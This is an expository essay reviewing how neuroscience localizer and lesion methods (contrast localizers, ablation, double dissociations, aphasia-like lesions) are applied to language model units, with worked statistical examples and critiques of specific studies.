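Han and colleagues chose units by estimating how much each one affected a model's answer. Neuroscientists can rarely measure such effects in healthy people, so they usually look for specialised tissue by recording what it responds to. Researchers now use the same method on language models. This method finds units that respond reliably, but often doesn't show what those units contribute.

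### Localizers in the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the activity of nearby neurons. The scanner gives one reading for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue that contains a great many neurons.

To find the areas that process language, researchers scan someone's brain while they read ordinary sentences and, for comparison, lists of non-words such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Both involve seeing letters and working out how they might sound, but only the sentences have familiar words and a meaning. A voxel that responds equally to both is probably involved in something that reading non-words also requires, so the researchers keep only the voxels that respond more to sentences.

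Researchers choose the voxels separately for each person. Language areas lie mostly in the frontal and temporal parts of the left hemisphere, but their exact position varies, so averaging over several people can blur a language area into its neighbours. The researchers then measure how the chosen voxels respond to material that was not used to choose them.

The language areas identified with fMRI respond little to music or arithmetic. People with damage confined to these areas lose much of their language but can largely still calculate, reason and work out what others are thinking. The evidence from brain damage is important because some neuroscientists doubt the fMRI evidence. Hanna and colleagues cite Murphy and Woolnough, who think research on the language network relies too heavily on selectivity measured with fMRI.

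### The same method in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this localizer to language models. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. After every layer, record each coordinate of the hidden state at the last token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates has 131,072 of these units.
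3. For each unit, calculate how clearly its activity, ignoring the sign, differs between the two conditions.
4. Keep the 1% of units with the strongest preference for sentences.
5. Test those units on new sentences and non-words.

The third step uses Welch's t-statistic,

$$t = \frac{\bar a_S - \bar a_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

where $\bar a_S$ and $\bar a_N$ are the unit's average activity for sentences and non-words, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of items. A unit scores highly if the difference is large compared with the unit's ordinary variation.

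The last step is necessary because there would be a top 1% even if the units' activity were pure noise. About 1,311 of the 131,072 units would then be selected, with t-values above roughly 2.3, but their apparent preference would vanish on new material. On new material, the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected still responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or to grammatical sentences made of invented words, and least to scrambled non-words. The brain's language areas show a similar pattern. The units also responded less to sums, computer code and random characters than to sentences.

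The researchers then removed the selected units from ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B normally continues with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its top 1% of language units, it mostly repeated the word "fool", but it still gave the usual continuation when a random 1% was removed instead. Removing just 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in scores on three sets of language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

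This is good evidence that the units matter, but not that they matter only for language. As AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without them can't understand a question about anything, so it fails every task given in words. A person with damaged language areas can still do sums on paper. The result would look much the same if the localizer had found units that all of the model's processing depends on. Some language tasks suffered much less than others, which counts slightly against this reading.

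### Reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried localizers for two other brain networks. One is the multiple demand network, which becomes more active as tasks get harder. They compared difficult sums with easy ones to find its counterpart. The other network supports theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe or want. Its usual localizer compares stories about a false belief with stories about a false photograph. In a false-belief story, someone might look for keys in a bowl, not knowing that a friend has moved them to a drawer. In a false-photograph story, a photograph or map shows how things used to be. Both require the reader to keep track of outdated information, but only false-belief stories require reasoning about what someone thinks.

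The results varied from model to model. If a model had a multiple demand network, removing it should have harmed performance on hard mathematics questions more than on easy ones. This happened clearly in only three of ten models. Removing the theory-of-mind units had a specific effect in four of ten. Averages over just those three or four models overstate the effect, because the models were chosen for showing it. Han and colleagues also found their weakest evidence of specialisation in social reasoning.

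Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), who include two of the same researchers, reported a larger test in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They tested 11 language models and five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. In each model, they compared removing the top 1% of units with removing a random 1% and with removing the 1% least active during the task.

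Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than both alternatives on any of the six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics questions, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the units from the mathematics localizer also harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the theory-of-mind units did.

However, the least active units are an awkward baseline, because a unit that ranks low for responding more to easy sums than to hard ones may still be important for arithmetic. This might explain the odd result for mathematics, but it can't explain why the top units did no more damage than random ones.

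The localizer may have been too small, with only ten stories of each kind. That is enough to find the theory-of-mind network in a person, but a language model has far more units than a brain scan has useful regions, and with so few stories, noise alone would put 1% of units above a t-value of about 2.55. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, therefore built much larger localizers. They started from four kinds of material that had worked in brain scanners, including stories about false beliefs and about economic games, and had GPT-5 write 100 new items for each condition. Their control units were those with t-values closest to zero, which responded about equally to both conditions, rather than those that responded more strongly to the comparison condition.

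Across 20 models and eight versions of the localizer, removing the selected units reduced performance on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. This was only 0.06 more than the reduction from removing the indifferent units, which served as the control. On the log-odds scale that such models normally use, 0.06 is at most about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The effect was similar for pragmatics (understanding what a speaker means beyond the literal words), where performance fell by 0.30, which was 0.07 more than in the control.

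Tsvilodub and colleagues take this as suggestive evidence that a model uses some of the same units for both abilities. They also predicted that performance would fall less on general language tests than on pragmatics, but the data did not support this. Performance on the language tests did not fall reliably, but the plausible range ran from a gain of 0.10 to a fall of 0.35, so it may have fallen as much as performance on theory of mind did. The study is better evidence than the earlier ones that theory-of-mind units exist, but the specific effect is small.

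### Units for grammar

The method has worked better for narrower abilities. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) looked for units involved in 67 points of English grammar. For each point they used 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not. In seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, they kept the 1% of units whose activity was most clearly stronger for the grammatical sentences.

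To test whether the selection was reliable, they split the pairs for each point of grammar into two halves and ran the localizer on each half separately. The two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the point of grammar, compared with 1% expected by chance. Removing the units chosen from one half of the pairs lowered accuracy on the other half by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. Two models account for much of this average effect, with falls of 20.9 and 12.7 points. The other five fell by an average of about 3.9 points, and one of them by just 0.8.

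If the models had general-purpose grammar units, the same units should have been selected for all 67 points of grammar, but no unit in any model was. Different points of grammar generally shared few units, though different kinds of agreement shared more. English has agreement between subject and verb ("the keys are"), between determiner and noun ("these keys"), and between a pronoun and the noun it refers to ("the girl saw herself"). Any two of these kinds shared roughly 15% to 23% of their units, whereas agreement and other points of grammar shared about 6% to 8%.

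Some units help with several kinds of agreement, which supports a broader description than "plural detector". The evidence that they concern grammar rather than meaning is less clear. Kryvosheieva and colleagues identified units using noun or verb swaps that changed only a sentence's meaning, and these overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, not far below 15%.

Similar groupings appeared in Russian and Chinese. In Gemma, which handles all three languages, agreement units overlapped by about 10% between English and Russian and 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement. This pattern would be hard to explain if the units were only responding to the layout of the English test sentences, so it strengthens the case that the localizer had found something to do with grammar.

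### Whether the method finds outliers

Hanna and colleagues explain the original language network differently. In many language models, the activity of a few units is up to 20 times greater than that of others in the same layer. Models depend on these outliers so heavily that even rounding their values can ruin performance. Hanna and colleagues argue that a localizer based on differences in activity will tend to find outliers, and that setting them to zero will then severely impair the model whether or not they have anything to do with language.

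The objection applies more strongly to removing units than to selecting them. Multiplying a unit's activity by 20 multiplies both the top and bottom of the t-statistic by 20, so large activity alone does not raise the score. But an outlier can still score highly if its activity is very steady. Suppose a unit's activity averages 20, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is 0.1 higher for sentences than for non-words. With 240 items of each kind, its t-value is about 5.5, although the difference is only 0.5% of its activity. Setting the unit to zero then changes its activity by 100 standard deviations, so the ablation tests something other than the small difference for which the localizer selected the unit.

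Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the localizer was just choosing outliers by taking only grammatical sentences and randomly labelling half of them "ungrammatical". If it chose units merely because their activations were large or highly variable, it should have kept choosing the same ones, but the sets from separate halves overlapped by only 1.03%, almost exactly the overlap expected by chance. This rules out selection by size alone, but the localizer could still be choosing consistent outliers that respond slightly to grammar.

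They also repeated the ablation by replacing each unit's activity with its average, which would leave a steady outlier almost unchanged. The selected units still mattered more than random ones, so outliers are unlikely to fully explain the result for the grammar units. The original language units need the same check, or a comparison with random units of similar size.

### What a set of units lacks

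Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, and fMRI depends on this. Suppose 1% of neurons preferred sentences and were scattered evenly through the cortex. Every voxel would contain the same small share of them, so no voxel would stand out and the localizer would find nothing. Localizers do find language areas, so neurons with this preference must cluster together.

A localizer in a network provides no such evidence, because researchers can read every unit separately. It would work equally well if the selective units had nothing in common but their response. Clustering also helps neuroscientists reject false positives. Noise tends to produce isolated voxels, so a large connected patch is unlikely to be an accident. Researchers can't check the top 1% of a network's units this way, because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. A "region" of a standard network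 is therefore only a set of units that a researcher has grouped together.

Even the choice of units can be partly arbitrary. In many current models, as in a linear autoencoder, one can rotate the entire hidden state without changing any output. Suppose one coordinate is on average one standard deviation higher for sentences than for the other items, while a second varies independently and has the same average for both. With 240 items of each kind, their t-values are about 11.0 and 0. After a 45-degree rotation, both are about 7.7. The model behaves identically, but a researcher would now report two moderately selective units instead of one very selective unit and one unselective one. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of describing a model's activity might reveal structure that their units do not.

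A functional explanation has to assign a function to some part of a system. The brain's face areas have borders, neighbours and a usual position, so we can ask how they came to be where they are. When a localizer selects units from dozens of layers of a neural network, we first need a reason to treat those units as one part.

### Giving units neighbours

Some researchers provide the missing layout by building it into the network. In a topographic network, each unit has a position on a two-dimensional sheet, and training encourages nearby units to respond alike. Earlier versions handled only one kind of input, such as images, and usually gave each layer a separate sheet. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, put the units for vision, hearing and language on a single sheet. They started from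 an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on about 4,500 videos, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{spatial}}$$

The first term kept the outputs close to the original model's. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, penalised mismatches between how strongly two units' responses correlated and how near the units were to each other.

The researchers then used localizers from human brain imaging and found clusters of units that preferred faces, scenes, written words, voices and other categories. The additional training had not specified these categories. The face cluster's average responses to ten kinds of stimulus correlated at 0.88 with those of the human face area. The correlations for scenes and written words were 0.63 and 0.61, and neither was statistically significant.

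The units were often only slightly selective. The face cluster had a selectivity of 0.36 standard deviations. If responses follow a normal distribution, a face would produce a stronger response than another stimulus in only about 60% of random pairings. Suppressing the most face-selective tenth of the vision units still reduced face identification to nearly zero, and left recognition of bodies, scenes and objects largely intact. Stimulating some of the face units made the model detect faces in nearly everything.

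The spatial term explains the clustering but apparently not the preferences, since a version of the model trained without it matched the human response patterns about as well. The term represents the burden of long connections, which constrains a brain but not an ordinary network. The experiment suggests that favouring short connections is enough to cluster similar units, though the researchers accept that development and patterns of input probably also shape the cortex.

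The spatial term also doesn't explain why a particular cluster is where it is. The term depends on the distances between units, so its value would stay the same if the whole map were reflected. A topographic network can therefore have real regions without the consistent positions that made neuroscientists look for an inherited plan.

The model's units led the researchers to predict two groupings in the brain that they had not seen described before, one for animals and one for natural landscapes. When they compared the corresponding scenes in brain recordings of people watching films, they found selective responses in the prefrontal cortex. These findings come from a single dataset, and nobody has tested whether these brain areas contribute to recognising animals or landscapes.

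### Grouping units that are active together

Other researchers do without a layout and group units by shared activity. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, borrowed independent component analysis, which neuroscientists use to find brain regions that become active together. The method treats the activity $x_i(t)$ of unit $i$ at token $t$ as a mixture of a few underlying signals,

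$$x_i(t) = \sum_k a_{ik}\,s_k(t)$$

and looks for signals $s_k$ that are as independent of one another as possible. The units with large values of $a_{ik}$ form network $k$. No one has to choose a contrast in advance, so the method can find groupings that nobody thought to look for.

Liu and colleagues analysed 100 texts each of news, encyclopedia entries, mathematics and code to obtain ten template networks. They then looked for these networks in other texts, counting a match if the overlap exceeded 0.2. Two networks of equal size reach this threshold when they share a third of their units.

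GPT-2 had 2,716 matches over the four kinds of text, a 3-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family had 648, and the 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM3 had only 19. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their work more finely, so that ten networks are too few to describe it. This may be right, but it needs testing with more networks and longer texts, because the same figures would also support the conclusion that larger models lack recurring networks of this kind.

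The researchers also report that switching off key networks, typically less than 2% of the units studied, seriously damaged performance. They mainly show that some groups of units recur, though they describe the networks as similar to those in the human brain. Two units can be active together because they respond to the same words, even if one helps to choose a verb and the other helps to track the topic.

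In 2024, Li and colleagues grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of a model's own units. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the hidden state, and features that tended to occur in the same texts also tended to have similar directions. The researchers called these groups "lobes", one of which was for mathematics and code. Reordering or rotating the units doesn't change the angles between directions, so the closeness of two features is a property of the network itself, unlike a unit's place in a list. But closeness here means similarity of direction, not a physical distance that wiring has to cross. It is a reason to group the features together, but not to think that the group has one function.

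### Why a response does not establish a function

In neuroscience, too, inferring what a cell does from what its activity follows can mislead. When an animal chooses repeatedly between two actions, its brain might keep an estimate of how rewarding each one is. Many researchers reported such "action values" in neurons of the striatum, a deep brain structure involved in learning from rewards. Elber-Dorozko's simulated decision-maker showed signs of such values without ever calculating them, which is a reason to doubt these reports. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, identify two ways in which the analyses behind the reports can go wrong.

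The first is that neural activity and action values both tend to change slowly from trial to trial. Two slow series often rise or fall together by accident. Suppose that an experiment has 200 trials and that each series has a correlation of 0.9 between one trial and the next. If the series are unrelated, the correlation between them has a standard deviation of approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\cdot\frac{1 + 0.9^2}{1 - 0.9^2}} \approx 0.22$$

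A test that treats the trials as independent assumes a standard deviation of about 0.07, so roughly half of all unrelated pairs would test as significant, instead of the intended 5%. One remedy is to compare a neuron's activity with the action values from a different session. These values drift in the same way, but the neuron can't have represented them, so the comparison shows how strong an accidental correlation can be.

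The second problem would remain even with unlimited data. An animal can learn to prefer the better action without estimating any values, by becoming a little more inclined to repeat whatever was just rewarded. Its inclination to choose the left-hand option then rises and falls with that option's value. Suppose some neurons track the difference between the two options' values, which is all the animal needs for choosing, and researchers call a neuron an action-value neuron if its activity is significantly related to exactly one value. If each relation has a 50% chance of reaching significance, independently of the other, they will mislabel half of these neurons.

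Neuroscientists still disagree about whether neurons in the striatum represent action values. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* defends the view that the brain represents them, but accepts that a genuine correlation between neural activity and action values is hard to demonstrate because both change slowly.

The first problem is less serious for most localizers in language models, because the model processes each sentence separately and nothing drifts from one to the next. It could affect methods that track activity through a continuous text, where neighbouring tokens share a topic. The second problem applies in full. A unit that responds more to false-belief stories than to false-photograph stories may be responding to who was present when an object moved, without representing anyone's beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues found evidence for this kind of possibility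 when removing units selected by two of their best localizers harmed object tracking about as much as it harmed theory of mind.

Better contrasts can exclude some alternative explanations. One could add stories in which people come and go and objects move, but nobody has a false belief. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried a related approach, keeping only units that responded more strongly to every theory-of-mind condition than to every control condition. Removing the units selected by this stricter rule did not give reliably different results from removing those selected by the simpler one.

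A more consistent response doesn't reliably show that a function depends on the units either. In Kryvosheieva and colleagues' study, performance on the points of grammar with the most consistent units was not significantly more likely to suffer when those units were removed. Tsvilodub and colleagues' localizer based on moral judgements was among the most consistent on new stories, but removing its units did not damage theory of mind any more specifically than removing unselective units did.

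## Finding functions by removing parts

Removing a part can show whether the rest of the system uses it, which the part's response alone doesn't show. Neuroscientists have reasoned about the brain this way since at least 1861, when the French surgeon Paul Broca described a patient who could barely speak and had damage to the left frontal lobe. The inference that the damaged tissue produces speech depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

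### From a loss to a function

In a single dissociation, damage impairs one task much more than another. Suppose that after a stroke, a man still reads most common words but gets half of the rare ones wrong. He may have lost a mechanism for rare words. But the invented scores below come from a single mechanism that handles every word, with accuracy

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-d)}}$$

where $r$ is the strength of the mechanism and $d$ is the difficulty of the word (1 for common words and 3 for rare ones).

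| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stroke ($r = 6$) | 99% | 95% |
| After the stroke ($r = 3$) | 88% | 50% |
| Fall | 11 points | 45 points |

Performance fell more on rare words only because they were harder. A single dissociation is therefore good evidence of separate mechanisms only if a general loss would affect both tasks equally.

A second patient who read 50% of common words and 88% of rare ones would rule out this explanation, because common words are easier at every value of $r$. Together, the two patients would show a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have long treated as much stronger evidence than a single dissociation.

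Even so, a single mechanism can produce a double dissociation if the two tasks respond differently to damage. Take two tasks with accuracies

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4(r-2)}}, \qquad p_2 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r-2)}}$$

A healthy person with $r = 6$ scores almost perfectly on both tasks. A patient with mild damage ($r = 3$) scores 98% on task 1 and 73% on task 2, while one with severe damage ($r = 1$) scores 2% on task 1 and 27% on task 2. The two patients do worse on different tasks, even though both have damage to the same mechanism.

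Researchers who compare patients also assume that the patients' brains were organised alike before the damage and haven't reorganised since. Chance differences can also mislead if researchers report only the most striking cases. Suppose that 100 patients have the same damage, and that their scores on two equally hard tasks vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The difference between a patient's two scores has a standard deviation of about 14 points. About two patients will score at least 28 points worse on task 1 than on task 2, and about two will have a gap at least that large in the other direction.

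In 1995, the cognitive scientist David Plaut showed that a network without a separate module for each task can produce a double dissociation. He used a network that he and Tim Shallice had trained to read words by way of their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters to units that encoded meaning. Another set led from those units to "clean-up" units and back, and turned a rough meaning into the nearest one the network had learned. Concrete words had many more features of meaning than abstract words and relied more on this clean-up. Damage to the connections from the letters therefore impaired abstract words more, while severe damage to the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more, even though both sets of connections helped with all the words. Plaut also found that equally large lesions in the same place had different effects, which is a reason not to rely on single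 patients.

Plaut's double dissociation reflected a real difference between parts of the network. The clean-up connections were for refining rough meanings, though a neuropsychologist would probably have guessed that they were for reading concrete words.

### What to put in place of a part

Stroke damage follows blood vessels, not the borders of brain regions, and researchers rarely have test results from before the stroke. In a neural network, researchers can remove exactly one attention head, test the network, restore the head and try another. They can use the same questions each time and compare the result with the effect of removing random heads. The weights don't change between tests, so the network can't relearn the task as a patient might.

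But unlike a stroke, ablation requires a researcher to choose a replacement value, because later components still take a number from the missing part as input. Suppose a unit's activity is 10 after "The keys on the cabinet" and 8 after "The key on the cabinet". A later component subtracts 9 from this activity, and a positive result favours "are" while a negative result favours "is". The researcher could replace the unit's activity on the plural sentence in three ways.

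| Replacement | Activity | Result | Effect on the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | +1 | Favours "are" |
| Zero | 0 | −9 | Favours "is" far more than any singular sentence does |
| The unit's mean | 9 | 0 | No preference |
| Its activity on the singular sentence | 8 | −1 | Favours "is" by the normal amount |

Zeroing a unit's activity can mislead even when the unit isn't an outlier. Hanna and colleagues warn that activity in a language model is rarely zero, so performance may fall only because zero is an abnormal value. Replacing the activity with its mean usually does less harm, but the mean can be abnormal too. For example, a unit whose activity is always either 0 or 10 may average 5, a value it never takes.

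Replacing a component's activity with its activity on another input avoids values the component would never produce. Han and colleagues used this method when they tested whether damage stayed within a domain. The result depends on which other input is used. Swapping "keys" for "key" tests for information about number, whereas swapping "keys" for "books", which is also plural, would probably leave the verb unchanged. The swap also misses anything the component does in the same way for both inputs. And although the swapped value is normal for the component, it may never occur together with the activity in the rest of the network.

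### Backups and missing parts

Zeroing can make a component seem more important than it is. Redundancy has the opposite effect, as a minimal example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. A network has an input $X$ that is 0 or 1. Two components, $A$ and $B$, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

If parts $A$ and $B$ carry the same signal, zeroing either one changes nothing, because the other still carries it. Someone who removed one part at a time would conclude that neither matters, yet the network fails when both are removed. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported a similar pattern in language models, where removing a component often made little difference because other pathways compensated. They called this the "hydra effect".

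Looking for a circuit doesn't solve the problem, because a circuit with only $A$ reproduces every output, and so does one with only $B$. A researcher who wants the smallest circuit has no reason to prefer either. We can show that the full explanation needs $A$ by setting it to 1 while the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which a circuit without $A$ can't explain. The same test shows that $B$ is needed too. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the backups.

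A part may contribute little to an ability even if removing it destroys that ability. Hanna and colleagues point out that such a removal shows that a unit is necessary for the task, not that it is sufficient or that researchers have found all the relevant units. For example, a model can't make a verb agree with "keys" unless some part brings that word into the network, but the same part is equally necessary for every other use of the word. On the causal-role theory, its function in agreement would at most be to deliver the word, not to determine the verb's form.

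### Chinese and English in 17 models

A test for a double dissociation should be easier in a network than in patients, because researchers can make both lesions in the same system. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tried this with Chinese and English in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, 32 for choosing units and 12 for testing. For each language, they ranked units by

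$$\text{importance}_i = \text{average of } \left|\,a_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\right|$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activity and $L$ is the loss on that language. They zeroed the units with the highest scores and measured how much more the loss rose on the target language than on the other one.

Removing the Chinese units harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English units harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Those five were therefore the only models to show the full double dissociation. In seven of the others, removing the English units was estimated to harm Chinese more than English, although none of these estimates differed reliably from zero.

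Wu and colleagues also calculated an interaction. If $D_{CE}$ is the rise in loss on English after removing the Chinese units, and the other terms follow the same pattern, the interaction is

$$(D_{CC} - D_{CE}) + (D_{EE} - D_{EC})$$

The interaction was significantly positive in all 17 models, which they interpret as evidence that each lesion harms its target language more in every model. A positive interaction alone doesn't show that. Suppose removing the Chinese units raises the loss by 12 on Chinese and 4 on English, while removing the English units raises it by 6 on Chinese and 2 on English. The loss rises three times as much on Chinese in both cases, so neither set of units is specific to a language. Yet the interaction is still positive, at $(12 - 4) + (2 - 6) = 4$. The two differences, 8 and −4, are close to those for the largest Llama model, 8.8 and −4.2. Chinese may be more fragile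 in such a model, much as rare words were in the patient. This explanation doesn't work for the five models in which each lesion harmed its target language more than the other.

The results also depended on how the researchers chose the units. In nine models, they repeated the test with the units whose activity differed most between the languages. Chinese and English lesions were then each selective in seven of the nine models. These equal counts suggest that the asymmetry between the languages disappears, though Wu and colleagues say that it "flips". The two rankings can pick out different units, since the most active units aren't always the most important.

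All these lesions set activity to zero, and some were drastic. For example, removing the Chinese units from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model raised the average loss per token by 10.7 on a Chinese sentence and by 0.5 on an English one. A rise of 10.7 makes the right token about 44,000 times less probable. Guessing evenly among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8, so the damaged model probably did about as badly on Chinese as even guessing, or worse. It may have lost its ability to process Chinese, or the zeros may have pushed it into a state in which it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activity with its mean and using more test sentences would strengthen the results.

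### Searching for a symptom

Wu and colleagues chose units for their importance and then looked at the impairment that removing them caused. One can also start from an impairment and search for a lesion that causes it. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a search for the counterpart of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but say little that makes sense.

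The researchers asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella and to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, two tasks that clinicians give to patients. To judge the answers, they trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia. They added a class for machine failures, such as endless repetition and stray brackets, because earlier lesion methods had often produced these. The classifier labelled 83.3% of unseen transcripts correctly.

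For each model, task and type of aphasia, the search had three steps:

1. Zero each attention head on its own, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier finds the target type in the resulting answer.
2. Zero the heads together in this order, adding more until the probability exceeds 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that the lesion can do without, as long as the probability stays above 0.5.

The search succeeded in 54 of 66 settings. It produced aphasia of some kind in all 22 combinations of model and task, Broca's aphasia in 15, and Wernicke's aphasia in 17. In the other 12 settings, the models produced machine failures. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90% of the damaged models' answers. In one case, zeroing 101 of the 1,600 heads in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model reduced its story to "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

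The researchers regard each lesion as isolating a circuit whose heads act together. When they zeroed the heads only while the model wrote, and not while it read the prompt, the aphasia disappeared in 53 of the 54 cases. In a typical lesion, restoring any one of 83% of the heads also ended the aphasia, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as machine failures and only 13% as normal speech.

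This is weak evidence that each head has its own role in the symptom. The third step had already restored the heads that the symptom didn't need, so the search partly guaranteed that the remaining ones would seem indispensable. Removing a random direction from the damaged models' hidden states also ended the aphasia in at least 50 of the 54 cases. The aphasia-like answers seem to occupy a narrow range between normal speech and nonsense, and almost any further change moves the model out of it.

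A bigger difficulty is the number of possible lesions. A model with 1,024 heads has about $3 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten. Even if only one set in a trillion gave a Broca-like answer to a particular prompt, about 300 billion sets would do so. Finding one shows that the model can produce the symptom, but not that those heads normally prevent it by doing a particular job. By contrast, a patient with Broca's aphasia had the stroke before anyone knew what symptoms it would cause.

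Such a lesion is more informative if it also produces the symptom on tasks and prompts that were not used to find it. The researchers tested the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia on the other task and on five new prompts, and the intended type appeared in only one of 184 answers. The classifier can recognise these types on other prompts. When the researchers instead added a direction derived from patients' transcripts to the hidden states of undamaged models, the classifier detected the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. So the search seems to have fitted each lesion to a single answer.

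Some damage did carry over to the new prompts, where 50 of the 54 lesions produced more signs of aphasia than the intact models showed. The typical damaged model got four of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 for the same models when intact. The lesions for the two types of aphasia also shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and when damaging a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made it more Wernicke-like too. These results suggest that the search found heads that language in general depends on, not separate mechanisms for grammar and meaning. The heads may matter for more than language, since the lesions also made the models worse at multiple-choice questions about history and world facts.

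Researchers disagree about whether damaged language models make errors like those of patients. In 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that damaging models that take both images and text could reproduce individual patients' mistakes in naming pictures. The same year, Roll and colleagues gave damaged language models a written aphasia test and concluded that the pattern of errors did not resemble human aphasia.

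### A chip with known functions

Nobody can check a conclusion about function in a brain or a language model against the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied a system where this check is possible, the MOS 6502 processor. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Engineers know what every part of it does. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in its registers (small internal stores). Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly.

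Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. In the lesion experiment, they left one transistor at a time permanently switched on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
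| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Removing some transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and removing others did the reverse. A neuroscientist with only these results might conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors". The results form a double dissociation, cleaner than any patient could provide because the damage was exact and the same chip ran both games.

No transistor on the chip is specifically for Donkey Kong. The chip came out in 1975 and the game in 1981, so nobody could have designed a transistor for it. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, and damaging one stops a game if the game needs that job before its first frame. If one game subtracts two numbers while starting up and another doesn't, damaging a transistor used only in subtraction will stop the first game but not the second.

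The lesion results still correctly showed that the two games depended on somewhat different transistors, and a causal-role theorist could say that one of these transistors has a function in running Donkey Kong. But it is a mistake to name that function after the task that revealed it, as with Plaut's network. A better description would cover what the transistor does whenever the chip uses it, and so would predict which other programs would not run without it.

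The choice of lesion and test matters here too. Jonas and Kording left each damaged transistor switched on, and switching it off instead might have stopped different games. They also tested only whether a game reached its first frame, so a transistor needed only after that would have counted as unnecessary.

Jonas and Kording then recorded from the undamaged chip. They treated each switch from off to on as a neuron's pulse and compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel just displayed. Some transistors were strongly tuned to a certain brightness, much as a neuron in V1 is tuned to a certain orientation. Jonas and Kording knew that the transistors they picked as examples were not directly involved in setting brightness. They suggest that the transistors' activity and the picture both changed as the game moved from one stage to another.

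Other standard methods gave mixed results. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over patches of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were side effects of the computation. When they analysed which patches influenced one another, they found some real connections and missed others. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors with a few signals, which recovered the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. None of these methods revealed how the chip reads and carries out instructions.

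### Whether the chip is a fair test

A processor is an unusual target for lesion studies because it is built to run any program. Donkey Kong and Space Invaders differ mostly in their code, which is stored outside the processor, so no one should expect to find the difference in the transistors. A trained network's abilities lie in its weights, so lesions might locate them more successfully. Jonas and Kording agree that the chip differs from the brain in important ways, including how it came about, and that we should be cautious about generalising from it. But they see little reason to think that the same methods would be more meaningful on a brain, where we don't know the right answer and so can't use it to catch mistakes.

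One could also object that Jonas and Kording used the methods naively, since no careful neuroscientist would test a part with three complicated behaviours and then name it after one of them. They accept that they would have learned more from the lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. But they reply that neuroscientists face the same problem, since even a simple task involves attention, perception and movement. This reply is less convincing for language models, because researchers can write thousands of sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is plural, which comes much closer to isolating one operation.

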